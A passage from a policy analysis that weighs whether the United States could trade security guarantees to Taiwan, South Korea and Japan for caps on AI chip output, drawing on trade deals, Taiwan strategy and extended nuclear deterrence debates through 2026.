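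Allies also have reason to resist a demand if they expect more to follow. Blankenship notes that conditional protection needs frequent renegotiation and that an ally may refuse early demands to discourage later ones. A chip cap would be especially prone to this problem because governments would have to revise the quotas as technology changed. Seoul might fight hard over even a generous first quota to avoid setting a precedent.

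A defender of the trade could reply that American protection has always had conditions. Japan provides bases. In the 1960s Washington told West Germany that at least six American divisions would stay if it kept buying American weapons. In 1973 Congress passed the Jackson-Nunn Amendment, which made troop levels in Europe depend on allied payments. NATO survived all of this. In 2016 Donald Trump answered a question about defending allies against Russia with "I don't know; have [allies] paid?" An ally that hears such remarks may prefer written conditions to ones that change with the president's mood.

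Explicitly exchanging a security guarantee for consent to the cap may even strengthen an alliance, because the protector would have something to lose if it left. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. These states are a hard test of an alliance's credibility, because their allies know they may soon have to fight. Poast's dissertation reports that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions than other buffer states, and that their allies broke fewer promises. Some of those allies may have been more committed from the start and added trade provisions for that reason.

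Trade kept benefiting both partners, whereas the United States would value a chip cap only as long as its president feared advanced AI. A later president who wanted more chips could see the ally's restraint as worthless or even harmful, and feel less bound by the promise made in exchange for it. The West German bargains also put a price on troop numbers, while NATO's duty to defend West Germany stayed in place.

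Washington could follow that example by declaring that its existing commitments would stand whatever an ally decided about chips, and offering only additional protection in return for a cap. An ally could then refuse without risking its present security. But it would also feel less pressure to agree, so the additional protection alone would have to make up for what the ally would lose under the cap.

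## Could a clear promise to defend Taiwan buy limits on its chip output?

A clear promise to defend Taiwan is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer it in exchange for a chip cap. American officials have publicly linked Taiwan's protection to its chip production, most directly in 2025, but this did not lead to a promise of defence. A cap could give other countries less reason to protect Taiwan, so an American promise would have to more than offset that loss to make Taiwan safer.

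### How strategic ambiguity works

The United States uses strategic ambiguity to restrain both Beijing and Taipei. China has to plan for American intervention, which makes an attack riskier. Taiwan cannot count on American help if it provokes a war by declaring independence, so it has a reason not to. Specialists call this dual deterrence. When Chinese officials asked in 1995 what the United States would do in a crisis over Taiwan, Joseph Nye, then an assistant secretary of defense, replied that nobody knew because it would depend on the circumstances.

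Suppose China values control of Taiwan at 100 and expects to lose 300 in a war with the United States. It will hold back if it puts the chance of American intervention above 33 percent. Suppose Taiwan's leaders value formal independence at 20, expect China to attack if they declare it, and would lose 50 if they had to fight alone. They will hold back if they put the chance of American intervention below 60 percent. Any shared estimate between 33 and 60 percent therefore deters both sides.

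The policy becomes harder to sustain as China grows stronger. If China would lose only 150 in a war, it will attack unless it thinks American intervention is at least 67 percent likely. But at 67 percent, Taiwan's leaders would be confident enough to declare independence, so no level of doubt about American intervention would deter both governments.

### Arguments for and against clarity

Strategic clarity would replace this doubt with a conditional promise. Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations proposed one in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, arguing that ambiguity was unlikely to deter an increasingly capable China. They wanted the president to say that the United States would respond to a Chinese attack, while repeating that it did not support Taiwanese independence. In the example, China would then expect near-certain intervention after an unprovoked attack, and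 Taiwan would expect little help after provoking one.

Bonnie Glaser, a Taiwan specialist, replied in the same magazine that a guarantee could provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. Chinese leaders might conclude that they were about to lose Taiwan for good and strike before the United States had enough forces in the region to keep its word.

The promise would also be hard to word. A pledge that covered only invasion might encourage China to try a blockade, or to seize one of the small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast. If the pledge covered every hostile act, the United States could be drawn into war over a minor clash. The condition on independence is vague too, because Taiwanese leaders can move towards independence without declaring it.

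In April 2001 President George W. Bush said the United States would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. The following year Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, described Taiwan and China as separate countries, and he later planned a referendum that angered Beijing. In December 2003 Bush publicly criticised him for seeming willing to change the status quo. Bush's promise may have emboldened Chen, but Chen also had his own reasons for these steps, including an election.

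Some analysts want a policy between the current ambiguity and a clear promise. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued in the Into Asia podcast episode *Taiwan on the Eve of the Summit* for "structured ambiguity", a more active form of deterrence than present policy allows. Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) points out that ambiguity deters only when backed by credible resolve, which applies to structured ambiguity too.

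### American policy after the summits of 2026

President Biden said several times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, and his aides insisted each time that policy had not changed. President Trump has moved away from that commitment. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that he had declined to answer when Xi asked whether he would defend Taiwan. He said only he knew the answer. In a Fox News interview, he accused Taiwan's leaders of "going independent because they want to get into a war" and said he did not want to travel 9,500 miles to fight one.

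Jacques deLisle (2026), in *Fearful Summitry*, notes that officials also signalled continuity. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called forced unification a "terrible mistake", and Trump said that nothing had changed. The United States did not move from "not supporting" Taiwanese independence to "opposing" it, as many in Taiwan had feared. But deLisle thinks Trump's comments suggest that the president would blame Taiwan for a war and stay out of it. By July, in FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), deLisle was describing American commitments as having an "unstrategic ambiguity", though he advised against reading too much into passing events.

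The later summits settled little about Taiwan. Trump and Xi did not discuss it in detail in Washington in September (Chew, *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the United States to do the right thing on Taiwan "to avoid the emergence of great turbulence", according to the Chinese account of the meeting (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*, 2026). In the same account, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence (Outlook India, *Trump Xi Taiwan*, 2026).

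This uncertainty makes a clear promise more valuable to Taipei, which has less reason to trust the present policy, but it also makes the promise less believable. A president who had recently complained about the distance to Taiwan would have to explain why he now accepted a duty to fight there. If he cited a chip quota, Beijing might doubt that he meant the promise.

### The 50-50 proposal

In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the television network NewsNation that he wanted a "50-50" split of chip production between Taiwan and the United States, and that he had already discussed this with Taipei. He recalled telling the Taiwanese, "It's vital for you to have us produce 50%," according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025).

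News outlets disagreed about what he wanted to split. Bloomberg understood him to mean that American factories should meet half of American demand. Liu's CNN report, *Taiwan says it will resist pressure from Washington*, described a demand that Taiwan move half of its own production capacity. That would be a much larger sacrifice because Taiwan also supplies the rest of the world.

Lutnick argued that the United States could not protect Taiwan while depending on it for almost all its advanced chips. A war would cut off the supply, and he asked how he was supposed to get the chips out: "You're going to put it on a plane?" He said that if the United States made half of them at home, it could do what it needed to do, but he did not say whether that meant fighting.

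Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025) quotes Lutnick as also suggesting "some kind of security guarantee" in return. The outlet's fuller report, *Taiwan pressured to move 50% of chip production to US*, explains that the guarantee would reassure the Taiwanese that they would not lose their silicon shield by moving production. This is compatible with Chung's reading of the same interview, in *Has Lutnick signalled the end of Taiwan’s ‘silicon shield’ against Beijing?*, as a warning that Washington could not guarantee Taiwan's defence unless a significant share of production moved.

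Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, was returning from trade talks in Washington when the dispute broke out. She said her team had not discussed a 50-50 split in that round and would not agree to one. Hsu Yu-chen, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), also objected. She called the demand "outright plunder" and said it would weaken the silicon shield and deprive Taiwan of its strategic leverage.

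Brian Hioe, writing in the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom*, doubted the proposal was feasible because chip factories take years to build. He also thought it might be Lutnick's personal initiative rather than settled policy. Lutnick floated an undefined guarantee on television, and there is no sign that Washington ever put it in writing. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Taipei would answer a serious offer. But the reaction suggests that Taiwanese politicians of both main parties would treat a request to limit chip production as a matter of national security as well as trade.

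### What the trade deal exchanged

Three and a half months later, on 15 January 2026, the two sides signed a memorandum on investment, and on 12 February they signed a longer trade agreement. Because Washington does not recognise Taiwan as a state, the signatories were the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, the unofficial offices that handle relations between the two.

| Subject | What Taiwan offered | What the United States offered |
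|---|---|---|
| Investment | At least $250 billion from companies, and at least $250 billion in government credit guarantees | Help in obtaining land, water and electricity for new plants |
| Tariffs | Lower or no tariffs on almost all American goods | A general tariff of at most 15 percent, down from 20 |
| Chips | Export controls aligned with American ones | Duty-free import quotas for companies that build American plants |
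| Defence | A defence budget above 3 percent of GDP | Work to "streamline and enhance defense trade" |

The chip quotas reward Taiwanese companies for moving production to the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, a Taiwanese company building a plant in the United States may import 2.5 times its planned capacity without paying any future chip tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the multiple drops to 1.5. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* cites an analyst's estimate that all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan would escape the tariff once 40 percent of its capacity was in the United States. At the 1.5 multiple, that 40 percent would give TSMC a quota equal to 60 percent of its capacity, enough to cover the remaining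 output even if Taiwan shipped all of it to the United States.

The American Institute in Taiwan and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* contains no promise to defend Taiwan. Its defence provisions mostly place obligations on Taiwan. Taipei "resolves" to raise its defence budget, and Washington will take Taiwan's security measures into account when it considers tariff exceptions. In the Presidential Office's *President Lai holds press conference following high-level national security meeting* (2026), President Lai Ching-te lists gains on tariffs, investment and economic security, but no American guarantee. The memorandum's full text was still unpublished in February, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What’s In the New US-Taiwan “Agreement on Reciprocal Trade”?* (2026). It could contain something more, but a promise would not deter Beijing if Beijing did not know about it.

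Lutnick nevertheless kept making the link in interviews. He said Taiwan had agreed to the investment because Trump was "vital to protecting them" and that the Taiwanese needed to "keep our president happy", according to The Star's *Lutnick warns Taipei to keep Trump ‘happy’* (2026). He also said chip companies that refused to build in the United States would probably have faced 100 percent tariffs, DW reported. That threat was much more specific than the protection Taipei could hope for in return.

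Taiwan may also have conceded less than it appears from the figures. Cheng said the $250 billion reflected companies' existing expansion plans, and she described the deal as "not an industrial relocation" in Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, estimated that less than 15 percent of TSMC's leading-edge capacity would be in the United States by the end of Trump's term, according to Domino Theory's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. A chip cap, by contrast, would require TSMC to abandon plans it wanted to carry out.

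The investment has since gone ahead faster than the tariff relief. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, an increase that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits to the January deal. By then the Supreme Court had struck down the emergency tariffs that the deal was supposed to reduce, according to FPRI (2026). The administration now plans to replace them under another law. In November it recommended a 15 percent rate for Taiwan, but Taipei does not expect a final decision until early 2027, according to Kuo's *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加* (2026). Taiwanese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for an American promise in its final legal form before any chip limits began.

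### Does the silicon shield work?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. Taiwan's chip industry is supposed to deter Beijing from attacking, because Chinese factories need Taiwanese chips, and to give Washington a reason to defend the island, because losing those chips would seriously harm the United States.

The United States does depend on Taiwan's chip factories. In May 2026 only one of TSMC's six planned Arizona factories was operating, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The paper argues that the AI boom could strengthen the shield by tying American companies more closely to Taiwanese ones. Lutnick also seems to have thought the shield gave Taiwan some protection, because otherwise he would not have needed to offer a substitute for it.

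Other evidence suggests that chips matter less to US support for Taiwan than many Taiwanese hope. The United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan in 1954, more than thirty years before TSMC existed. It sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, when TSMC was much smaller and did not yet lead the industry. American leaders had other reasons to act, including Taiwan's location, and still have them.

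The silicon shield probably deters Beijing less than it once did. American export controls already limit China's access to the best AI chips, so it would lose fewer of them in a war, though it still buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan. China sends aircraft and ships around the island every day, so the shield, if it works at all, deters invasion but not lesser forms of pressure.

Dependence on Taiwan's chips can also make the United States want to end that dependence. Lutnick described Taiwan's dominance as a danger to the United States, and Trump told Fox News in May that he would like all of Taiwan's chipmakers to move to America, according to Fortune (2026). And a country can keep a factory from an enemy without defending it. Hioe notes that Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, has talked of bombing TSMC in wartime so that China could not capture it.

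China has not invaded Taiwan in recent decades, but the danger of a seaborne assault and the possibility of American intervention would explain that even if Taiwan made no chips. The peace therefore does not show whether chips protect the island. They probably add something to the American interest in Taiwan, but nobody knows how much.

### What a cap would do to the shield

Suppose the United States will fight for Taiwan only if standing aside would harm it more than a war would. Let C be the harm from losing Taiwan's chips, S the harm to other US interests, such as its position in the Pacific, and R the harm to the US reputation from breaking a promise. The United States then fights if C + S + R is greater than W, the expected harm from the war.

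Suppose C is 30, S is 50 and W is 70, and R is zero because there is no promise. The total of C, S and R is 80, which is more than W, so the United States fights. If a cap reduces C to 15, the total falls to 65 and the United States does not fight. A promise would have to add more than 5 to R for the United States to fight, and 15 to leave Taiwan as safe as it was before the cap. Only a promise that adds more than 15 would make Taiwan safer, and so give it something in exchange for its lost income.

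A cap could lower C because annual output would be smaller, so the United States would lose fewer new chips if supply were interrupted. Data centres would keep using the chips they already had. A president who thought the world was making too many AI chips would also have less reason to fear an interruption. A ban on large training runs alongside the cap would lower C further.

The opposite argument is that scarcity would make each remaining factory more valuable. If Taiwan makes 90 of every 100 AI chips and a cap cuts world output by a tenth, Taiwan makes 81. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, the price rises by 23 percent, so those 81 chips are worth as much as 100 were before. With fewer plants elsewhere, buyers would also wait longer to replace Taiwan's output after a war. The cap would not cover the processors TSMC makes for phones, cars and ordinary computers, so the world would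 still need Taiwan for those.

A cap would also give the United States a new reason to keep China from capturing Taiwan's chip factories, since China could use them to break the limit on a large scale. But this might not make the people of Taiwan safer, because the United States could keep the factories from China by destroying them.

The scarcity argument works best if Taiwan keeps its share of production. Suppose a cap freezes world output at 100 units, with Taiwan making 90 and other producers 10. If new American plants then supply 20 units, Taiwan's output has to fall to 70. Without a cap, world output might double to 200, and Taiwan's output would still grow to 140 if American plants made 40 and the others 20. TSMC's Arizona expansion adds to its business in a growing market, but under a cap it would take work from the company's factories in Taiwan.

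A cap could thus bring about much of what Lutnick asked for in 2025 and Taiwan refused. Taipei would probably insist on a guaranteed share of the total, or on stopping new plants in Arizona as well. Either demand would conflict with the January deal, which gives TSMC its full tariff exemption only after it moves a large part of its capacity to the United States. Washington would have to choose between limiting chip production and bringing it home, or at least rewrite the quota formula.

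### Four ways to make the promise

An American promise could take several legal forms, but none can force a future president to send troops, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, no treaty authorises the use of force unless Congress passes a law specifically authorising it. The form of the promise can still affect how politically damaging it would be for a president not to defend Taiwan.

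| Form | Who must approve it | What it could add | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | The president | A public commitment with no legal force | Another statement |
| Joint resolution | Both houses of Congress and the president | Permission to use force, granted before a crisis | A later law, or an expiry date |
| Amended Taiwan Relations Act | Both houses of Congress and the president | A lasting policy of defending Taiwan | A later law |
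| Defence treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | A duty under international law | Usually a year's notice |

A president could immediately issue a statement promising to defend Taiwan. Haass and Sacks suggested doing this, along with issuing an executive order. Biden's remarks show that a statement may mean little without further steps, since his own aides qualified them and his successor declined to repeat them. A prepared statement backed by the whole government would carry more weight, but it would still be a poor trade for Taiwan if it had to give up building new factories.

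Congress has passed a joint resolution on defending Taiwan before. In January 1955, during the first Taiwan Strait crisis, President Eisenhower asked Congress for authority to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands. Congress agreed within days, by 410 votes to 3 in the House and 85 to 3 in the Senate. The Formosa Resolution let the president use force "as he deems necessary", so it did not require him to. Congress repealed it in 1974.

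In recent years some Republicans have introduced bills to grant similar authority, without success. According to deLisle, Taiwan still has fairly strong support from both parties in Congress, so a resolution might pass if a president asked for it. It would remove one source of delay in a crisis and put many legislators on record.

Congress could amend the Taiwan Relations Act to replace the duty to consult on "appropriate action" with a commitment to meet the "common danger", as in the US-Japan treaty. The amendment would need majorities in both chambers and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. It would last longer than a statement and would not require the United States to recognise Taiwan. But it would reopen a law that both parties have relied on since 1979, and opponents could use the debate to weaken other parts of it.

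A treaty would be the most binding promise, but it is almost certainly out of reach. It would need the votes of 67 senators and would contradict the terms on which Washington recognised Beijing, which included ending the earlier defence treaty. China would probably treat it as recognition of a separate Taiwanese state. The United States would be taking its greatest risk of war to obtain a chip agreement that, in most designs, also needs China's cooperation.

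That leaves a presidential statement backed by a joint resolution as the most plausible offer. In return, Taiwan might agree to a modest request, such as delaying some of TSMC's planned plants while keeping its share of world production. The offer looks too weak to persuade Taiwan to close working factories or give up growth indefinitely.

Taipei would also need its legislature to approve its side of the bargain. Lai's party has no majority there, and the KMT has already attacked both the 50-50 proposal and the trade agreement. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported that as of 26 November, more than nine months after signing the trade agreement, the government had still not sent it to the legislature because it was waiting for Washington to settle the tariffs. Limits on TSMC would be much harder to pass than lower duties on American cars, and opposition legislators would want to see exactly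 what the United States had promised before they voted.

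## What would South Korea and Japan ask for on nuclear protection?

The United States already promises to protect South Korea and Japan with its nuclear weapons. In return for accepting a chip cap, the two allies could ask Washington to make that promise more believable, or to help them depend on it less. South Korea would probably want to make its own reactor fuel and build nuclear-powered submarines, but Washington already agreed to support both in November 2025 as part of a trade and investment deal. Japan already has the right to make reactor fuel, and its government is deciding whether to let American nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency.

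### Why nuclear protection is hard to believe

Extended deterrence, the threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally, is harder to believe than a nuclear state's threat to retaliate for an attack on its own cities. An American president would have to risk Los Angeles or Chicago to avenge Seoul or Tokyo. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and France went on to build its own nuclear force.

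South Korea has had more reason to doubt American protection since 2017, when North Korea tested missiles that could reach the US mainland. Until then, the United States could threaten North Korea without putting its own cities at much risk. Analysts use the term "decoupling" for the danger that an enemy able to strike the protector may deter it from defending its ally.

Suppose the United States would lose 100 units of value in alliances and reputation if it failed to respond to a nuclear attack on South Korea, and 1,000 if it retaliated and North Korea then struck American cities. Retaliation would make sense only if the chance of such a strike were below 10 percent. A larger North Korean arsenal raises that chance, and missile defences lower it. American troops in South Korea increase what the United States would lose by not responding.

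Deterring an enemy takes much less certainty than reassuring an ally. If North Korea would gain 50 units from a nuclear attack and lose 1,000 from American retaliation, any chance of retaliation above 5 percent should stop it. But a South Korean government that put the chance at 6 percent would still feel almost unprotected. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, thought 5 percent credibility was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. Allies may therefore keep asking for more reassurance even when the enemy already takes the threat seriously.

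In 2026 Seoul had more reason to worry about both the North Korean threat and US protection. A new North Korean plant could raise the country's capacity to enrich uranium by about 75 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in AsiaOne's *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026). In August President Trump made a friendly approach to North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, and criticised Seoul. Analysts worried that Trump's unpredictability could strain American alliances in Asia, according to CNA's *South Korea and US vow close cooperation on North Korea* (2026).

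### What the two allies have now

In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might build nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later, he and President Biden adopted the Washington Declaration, in which Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's obligations under the NPT and its reliance on American protection. Biden promised to make every effort to consult Seoul before using nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. He also promised to send American nuclear forces to the area more visibly. A submarine armed with nuclear missiles visited Busan that July, the first such visit in about four decades.

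The two presidents also created the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG), which gives South Korean officials more insight into American nuclear planning for a war with North Korea. The officials have no veto, and only the American president can order the use of American nuclear weapons.

This is a recent example of an ally promising restraint and receiving better protection in the same document. But neither country gave up much, since South Korea stopped nothing it was doing at the time and the United States mainly offered meetings, information and visits. A chip cap would require a real sacrifice, so more consultation would probably not be enough.

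The NCG has continued since both presidents who created it left office. At its sixth meeting, in Seoul in June 2026, officials reviewed information sharing, crisis procedures, joint exercises and public messages. They reaffirmed the goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, according to Prokerala's *South Korea, US reaffirm goal of North Korea denuclearisation* (2026). Xi Jinping and Kim had left that goal out of the account of their summit the same week. The governments scheduled a seventh meeting in Washington for 7–8 December, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026).

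Higher-level talks have gone less smoothly. The two defence ministers usually meet every autumn, but they moved their 2026 meeting from October to November, then to December, and then to early 2027 (Bahk 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*). Seoul had hoped to use the meeting to make progress on wartime operational control, the authority to command South Korean troops in a war. If war broke out today, an American general would hold that authority. If it passes to a South Korean general, the allies will have to work out how a Korean-led conventional campaign would fit with nuclear decisions made in Washington.

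Japan and the United States have held regular talks on extended deterrence since 2010. In December 2024 they announced guidelines that strengthen their consultation procedures and coordinate what the two governments tell adversaries. They did not publish the text, but Japanese newspapers reported that the guidelines allow Tokyo to give its views on American use of nuclear weapons through the alliance's normal channels. Even so, in June 2026 the junior party in Japan's governing coalition called for new consultations with Washington to make nuclear deterrence more effective.

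### What South Korea wants, and what it has already obtained

Any new bargain would start from the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), which records what Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed after their summit in October 2025. The table compares its terms with progress by early December 2026.

| Likely South Korean request | What Washington agreed in November 2025 | Progress by December 2026 |
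|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel | Support for "the process that will lead to" both | Talks stalled, no consent |
| Nuclear-powered submarines | Approval to build them, and work on finding fuel | Seoul has a building plan but no fuel agreement |
| A larger part in nuclear planning | More cooperation through the NCG | Regular meetings, no shared control |
| Return of American nuclear weapons | Nothing | Nothing |

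Enrichment and reprocessing can produce reactor fuel or material for weapons. South Korea has 26 power reactors and buys enriched fuel for them abroad. Its storage sites for used fuel are filling up, and supporters of reprocessing hope it would reduce the waste. South Korea's civil nuclear agreement with the United States, called a 123 agreement after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, runs until 2035. It requires American consent before South Korea enriches American uranium or reprocesses fuel covered by the agreement.

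In the fact sheet, Washington supported a process limited by the existing agreement and American law, but it did not give that consent. Lee said the document took so long partly because the US government had to coordinate internally on enrichment, reprocessing and submarines, according to The Korea Daily's *The Korea-U.S. fact sheet and what it means*.

Formal negotiations to carry out the agreement opened on 2 June 2026, according to Park's *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (2026). By July the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were moving far more slowly than expected, and the Korean journalist Yoo Shin-mo wrote that progress depended on restoring trust. Ji reported in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (2026) that the security talks had effectively stalled since the first meeting.

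Seoul has made most of the progress on submarines. The vessels would be nuclear-powered but carry conventional weapons, and they could stay underwater much longer than South Korea's current submarines. The arms procurement agency approved the basic plan on 6 November. It aims to sign a contract by the end of 2027, launch the first boat in the mid-2030s and deploy it later that decade. Washington has agreed that the boats may use uranium enriched to below 20 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Arms review committee approves plan for nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

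South Korea still has no agreement on who will supply fuel for its planned nuclear-powered submarines. Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* that Seoul wants a separate arrangement under the part of US law that covers military nuclear cooperation, which would avoid rewriting its civil nuclear agreement with Washington. Its model is AUKUS, the partnership through which the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Seoul and Washington had held only one vice-ministerial consultation on this by early November.

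Congress could make both requests harder to meet. Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, told Bahk that many Democrats care strongly about nonproliferation and could add conditions when they take control of Congress in January 2027. The party has not taken a position against the submarines, and a South Korean defence official said both parties have long supported the alliance. Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, warned in June that talk of South Korean nuclear weapons could complicate the negotiations, according to Lee Hyo-jin's *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation* (2026).

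Some South Korean conservatives want American nuclear weapons back in the country. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the last of them in 1991. In 2024 Roger Wicker, a senior Republican senator, called on Washington to consider returning them. Nothing in the fact sheet suggests that Lee asked for this. In it, he and Trump recommitted to removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, a goal that would be harder to defend if American ones were in the South.

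Returning the weapons would give South Koreans visible evidence of American commitment, which would help meet the 95 percent credibility that Healey said was needed to reassure allies. The military benefit is less clear, because American submarines and bombers can already reach North Korea and would be harder to destroy than a known storage site. China would probably object fiercely. When the United States placed a missile-defence battery in South Korea in 2017, Beijing punished South Korean companies. The weapons also would not guarantee that South Korea refrained from building its own, since Park Chung-hee's nuclear weapons programme began while American weapons were stationed there.

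### Japan's debate about American weapons

Japan would not need to ask for the rights South Korea is seeking. A nuclear agreement with the United States has given it advance consent to reprocess used fuel since 1988, and it enriches uranium at home. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most stored in Britain and France. Its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has been delayed more than two dozen times, but Japan is already much closer than South Korea to being able to build nuclear weapons.

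Japan's present debate concerns its self-imposed three non-nuclear principles, which Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced in 1967 and parliament endorsed in 1971. Under them, Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. The ban on entry was weaker in practice, because during the Cold War a secret understanding let American ships with nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports under certain conditions, as Lu (2026) recalls in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*.

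Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi favoured changing Japan's ban on the entry of nuclear weapons before she took office. In June 2026 her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called for a "realistic review" of the ban. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) relays a Mainichi newspaper report that the prime minister's office had urged the party to go further than Takaichi's own party could. One reason for the review is that American submarines carrying a new nuclear cruise missile might call at the US base in Yokosuka. The United States is still developing the missile and expects to deploy it after 2032.

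In October Takaichi told parliament that the government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). The Jiji news agency's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported that by November the government was considering keeping all three principles while adding an exception for emergencies to its main security documents. The government planned to revise those documents by the end of the year.

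The exception would build on a position set out in 2010 by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister in a more liberal government. He said that if Japan could not be kept safe without a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it and then explain the decision to the public. An official quoted in Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) wanted the new documents to state the exception explicitly. The coalition's talks also cover whether Japan should acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

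Atsuko Higashino, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, argued in The Japan Times' *Deterrence can be enhanced without nonnuclear rule change, professor says* (2026) that Japan should leave the issue out of the revised documents. Lu, writing for China's state news agency, goes much further and presents an exception as the easiest way for Japan to become a nuclear power. That overstates the change, because a visiting American submarine would stay under American command and Japan would still not own or produce a bomb.

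For a chip deal, the timing of Japan's decision to open its ports matters more than the wording. If Japan opens them on its own, Washington cannot later present that as a favour to Tokyo. Japan would be removing an obstacle to American forces, and could reasonably ask for something in return. Washington could still offer Japan a firmer role in nuclear planning, regular visits by nuclear-armed submarines once they carry the new missile, or reactor technology and fuel for Japanese submarines. However, the missile will not be ready for years, and South Korea's experience suggests that the Japanese submarines would take even longer.

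### Can Washington sell the same concession twice?

South Korea has already made large commitments in return for American support. In the 2025 deal, it promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding, and to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. It also planned to raise defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP. In return it obtained lower tariffs and the nuclear terms. An American negotiator who now offered support for enrichment in exchange for a chip cap would be asking Seoul to make another concession for support that was already part of that deal.

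Washington could argue that its existing deal with Seoul promises only support, and that a binding agreement would be a new concession. Consenting to an enrichment plant goes further than backing a process, and supplying a submarine's fuel goes further than approving the submarine. A dated fuel contract, or advance consent like Japan's, would be much more valuable to Seoul than the present text. But South Koreans would probably see the offer as a demand for something more in return for keeping an old promise, and it would give them reason to expect another demand later.

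The 2025 deal has already shown how this kind of linkage can go wrong. Its commitments do not legally depend on one another, yet South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that delays in the investment projects had held up the security talks. Under a chip deal, a quarrel over one year's HBM quota could likewise stop work on submarines. The two governments could also still be arguing about the 2025 investments when they begin to negotiate a cap. Seoul does not have to provide more than $20 billion a year towards the $200 billion of investment outside shipbuilding, so that part alone could take ten years.

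The commercial value of enrichment is also small next to the chip industry. A large reactor needs roughly 130,000 units of enrichment work a year. At about $200 a unit, enrichment for South Korea's 26 reactors would cost around $0.7 billion a year. Making the fuel at home would not save all of that, since South Korea would have to build and run the plant. Losing a tenth of their HBM profit would cost SK Hynix and Samsung about $5.7 billion a year, even on a low estimate of that profit.

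Secure fuel supplies are worth more than their price, especially if a war or a political dispute interrupts imports. But enrichment could offset a serious loss of chip income only if South Korean leaders placed a high value on nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly. Latency would therefore have to make the concession valuable enough to trade, and it is also what worries nonproliferation officials most.

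### Is nuclear latency manageable?

One argument for letting South Korea enrich uranium is that Japan has had the same technology for decades without building a bomb. The NPT allows civilian enrichment under inspection. The Korean editor Maru Kim argues in *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington’s Nuclear Rules* (2026) that American limits once addressed a real risk, but that South Korea and the fuel market have since changed. South Korea also has much to lose by breaking its promises, because sanctions would badly hurt a country that depends on exports, foreign uranium and the American alliance.

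Latency might even make a bomb less likely, because a government that could build weapons fairly quickly if the United States left has less reason to build them while it stays. Washington could limit the risk further by allowing enrichment but not reprocessing, capping enrichment well below weapons grade, and requiring South Korea to buy or lease centrifuges in sealed units that its engineers could not copy.

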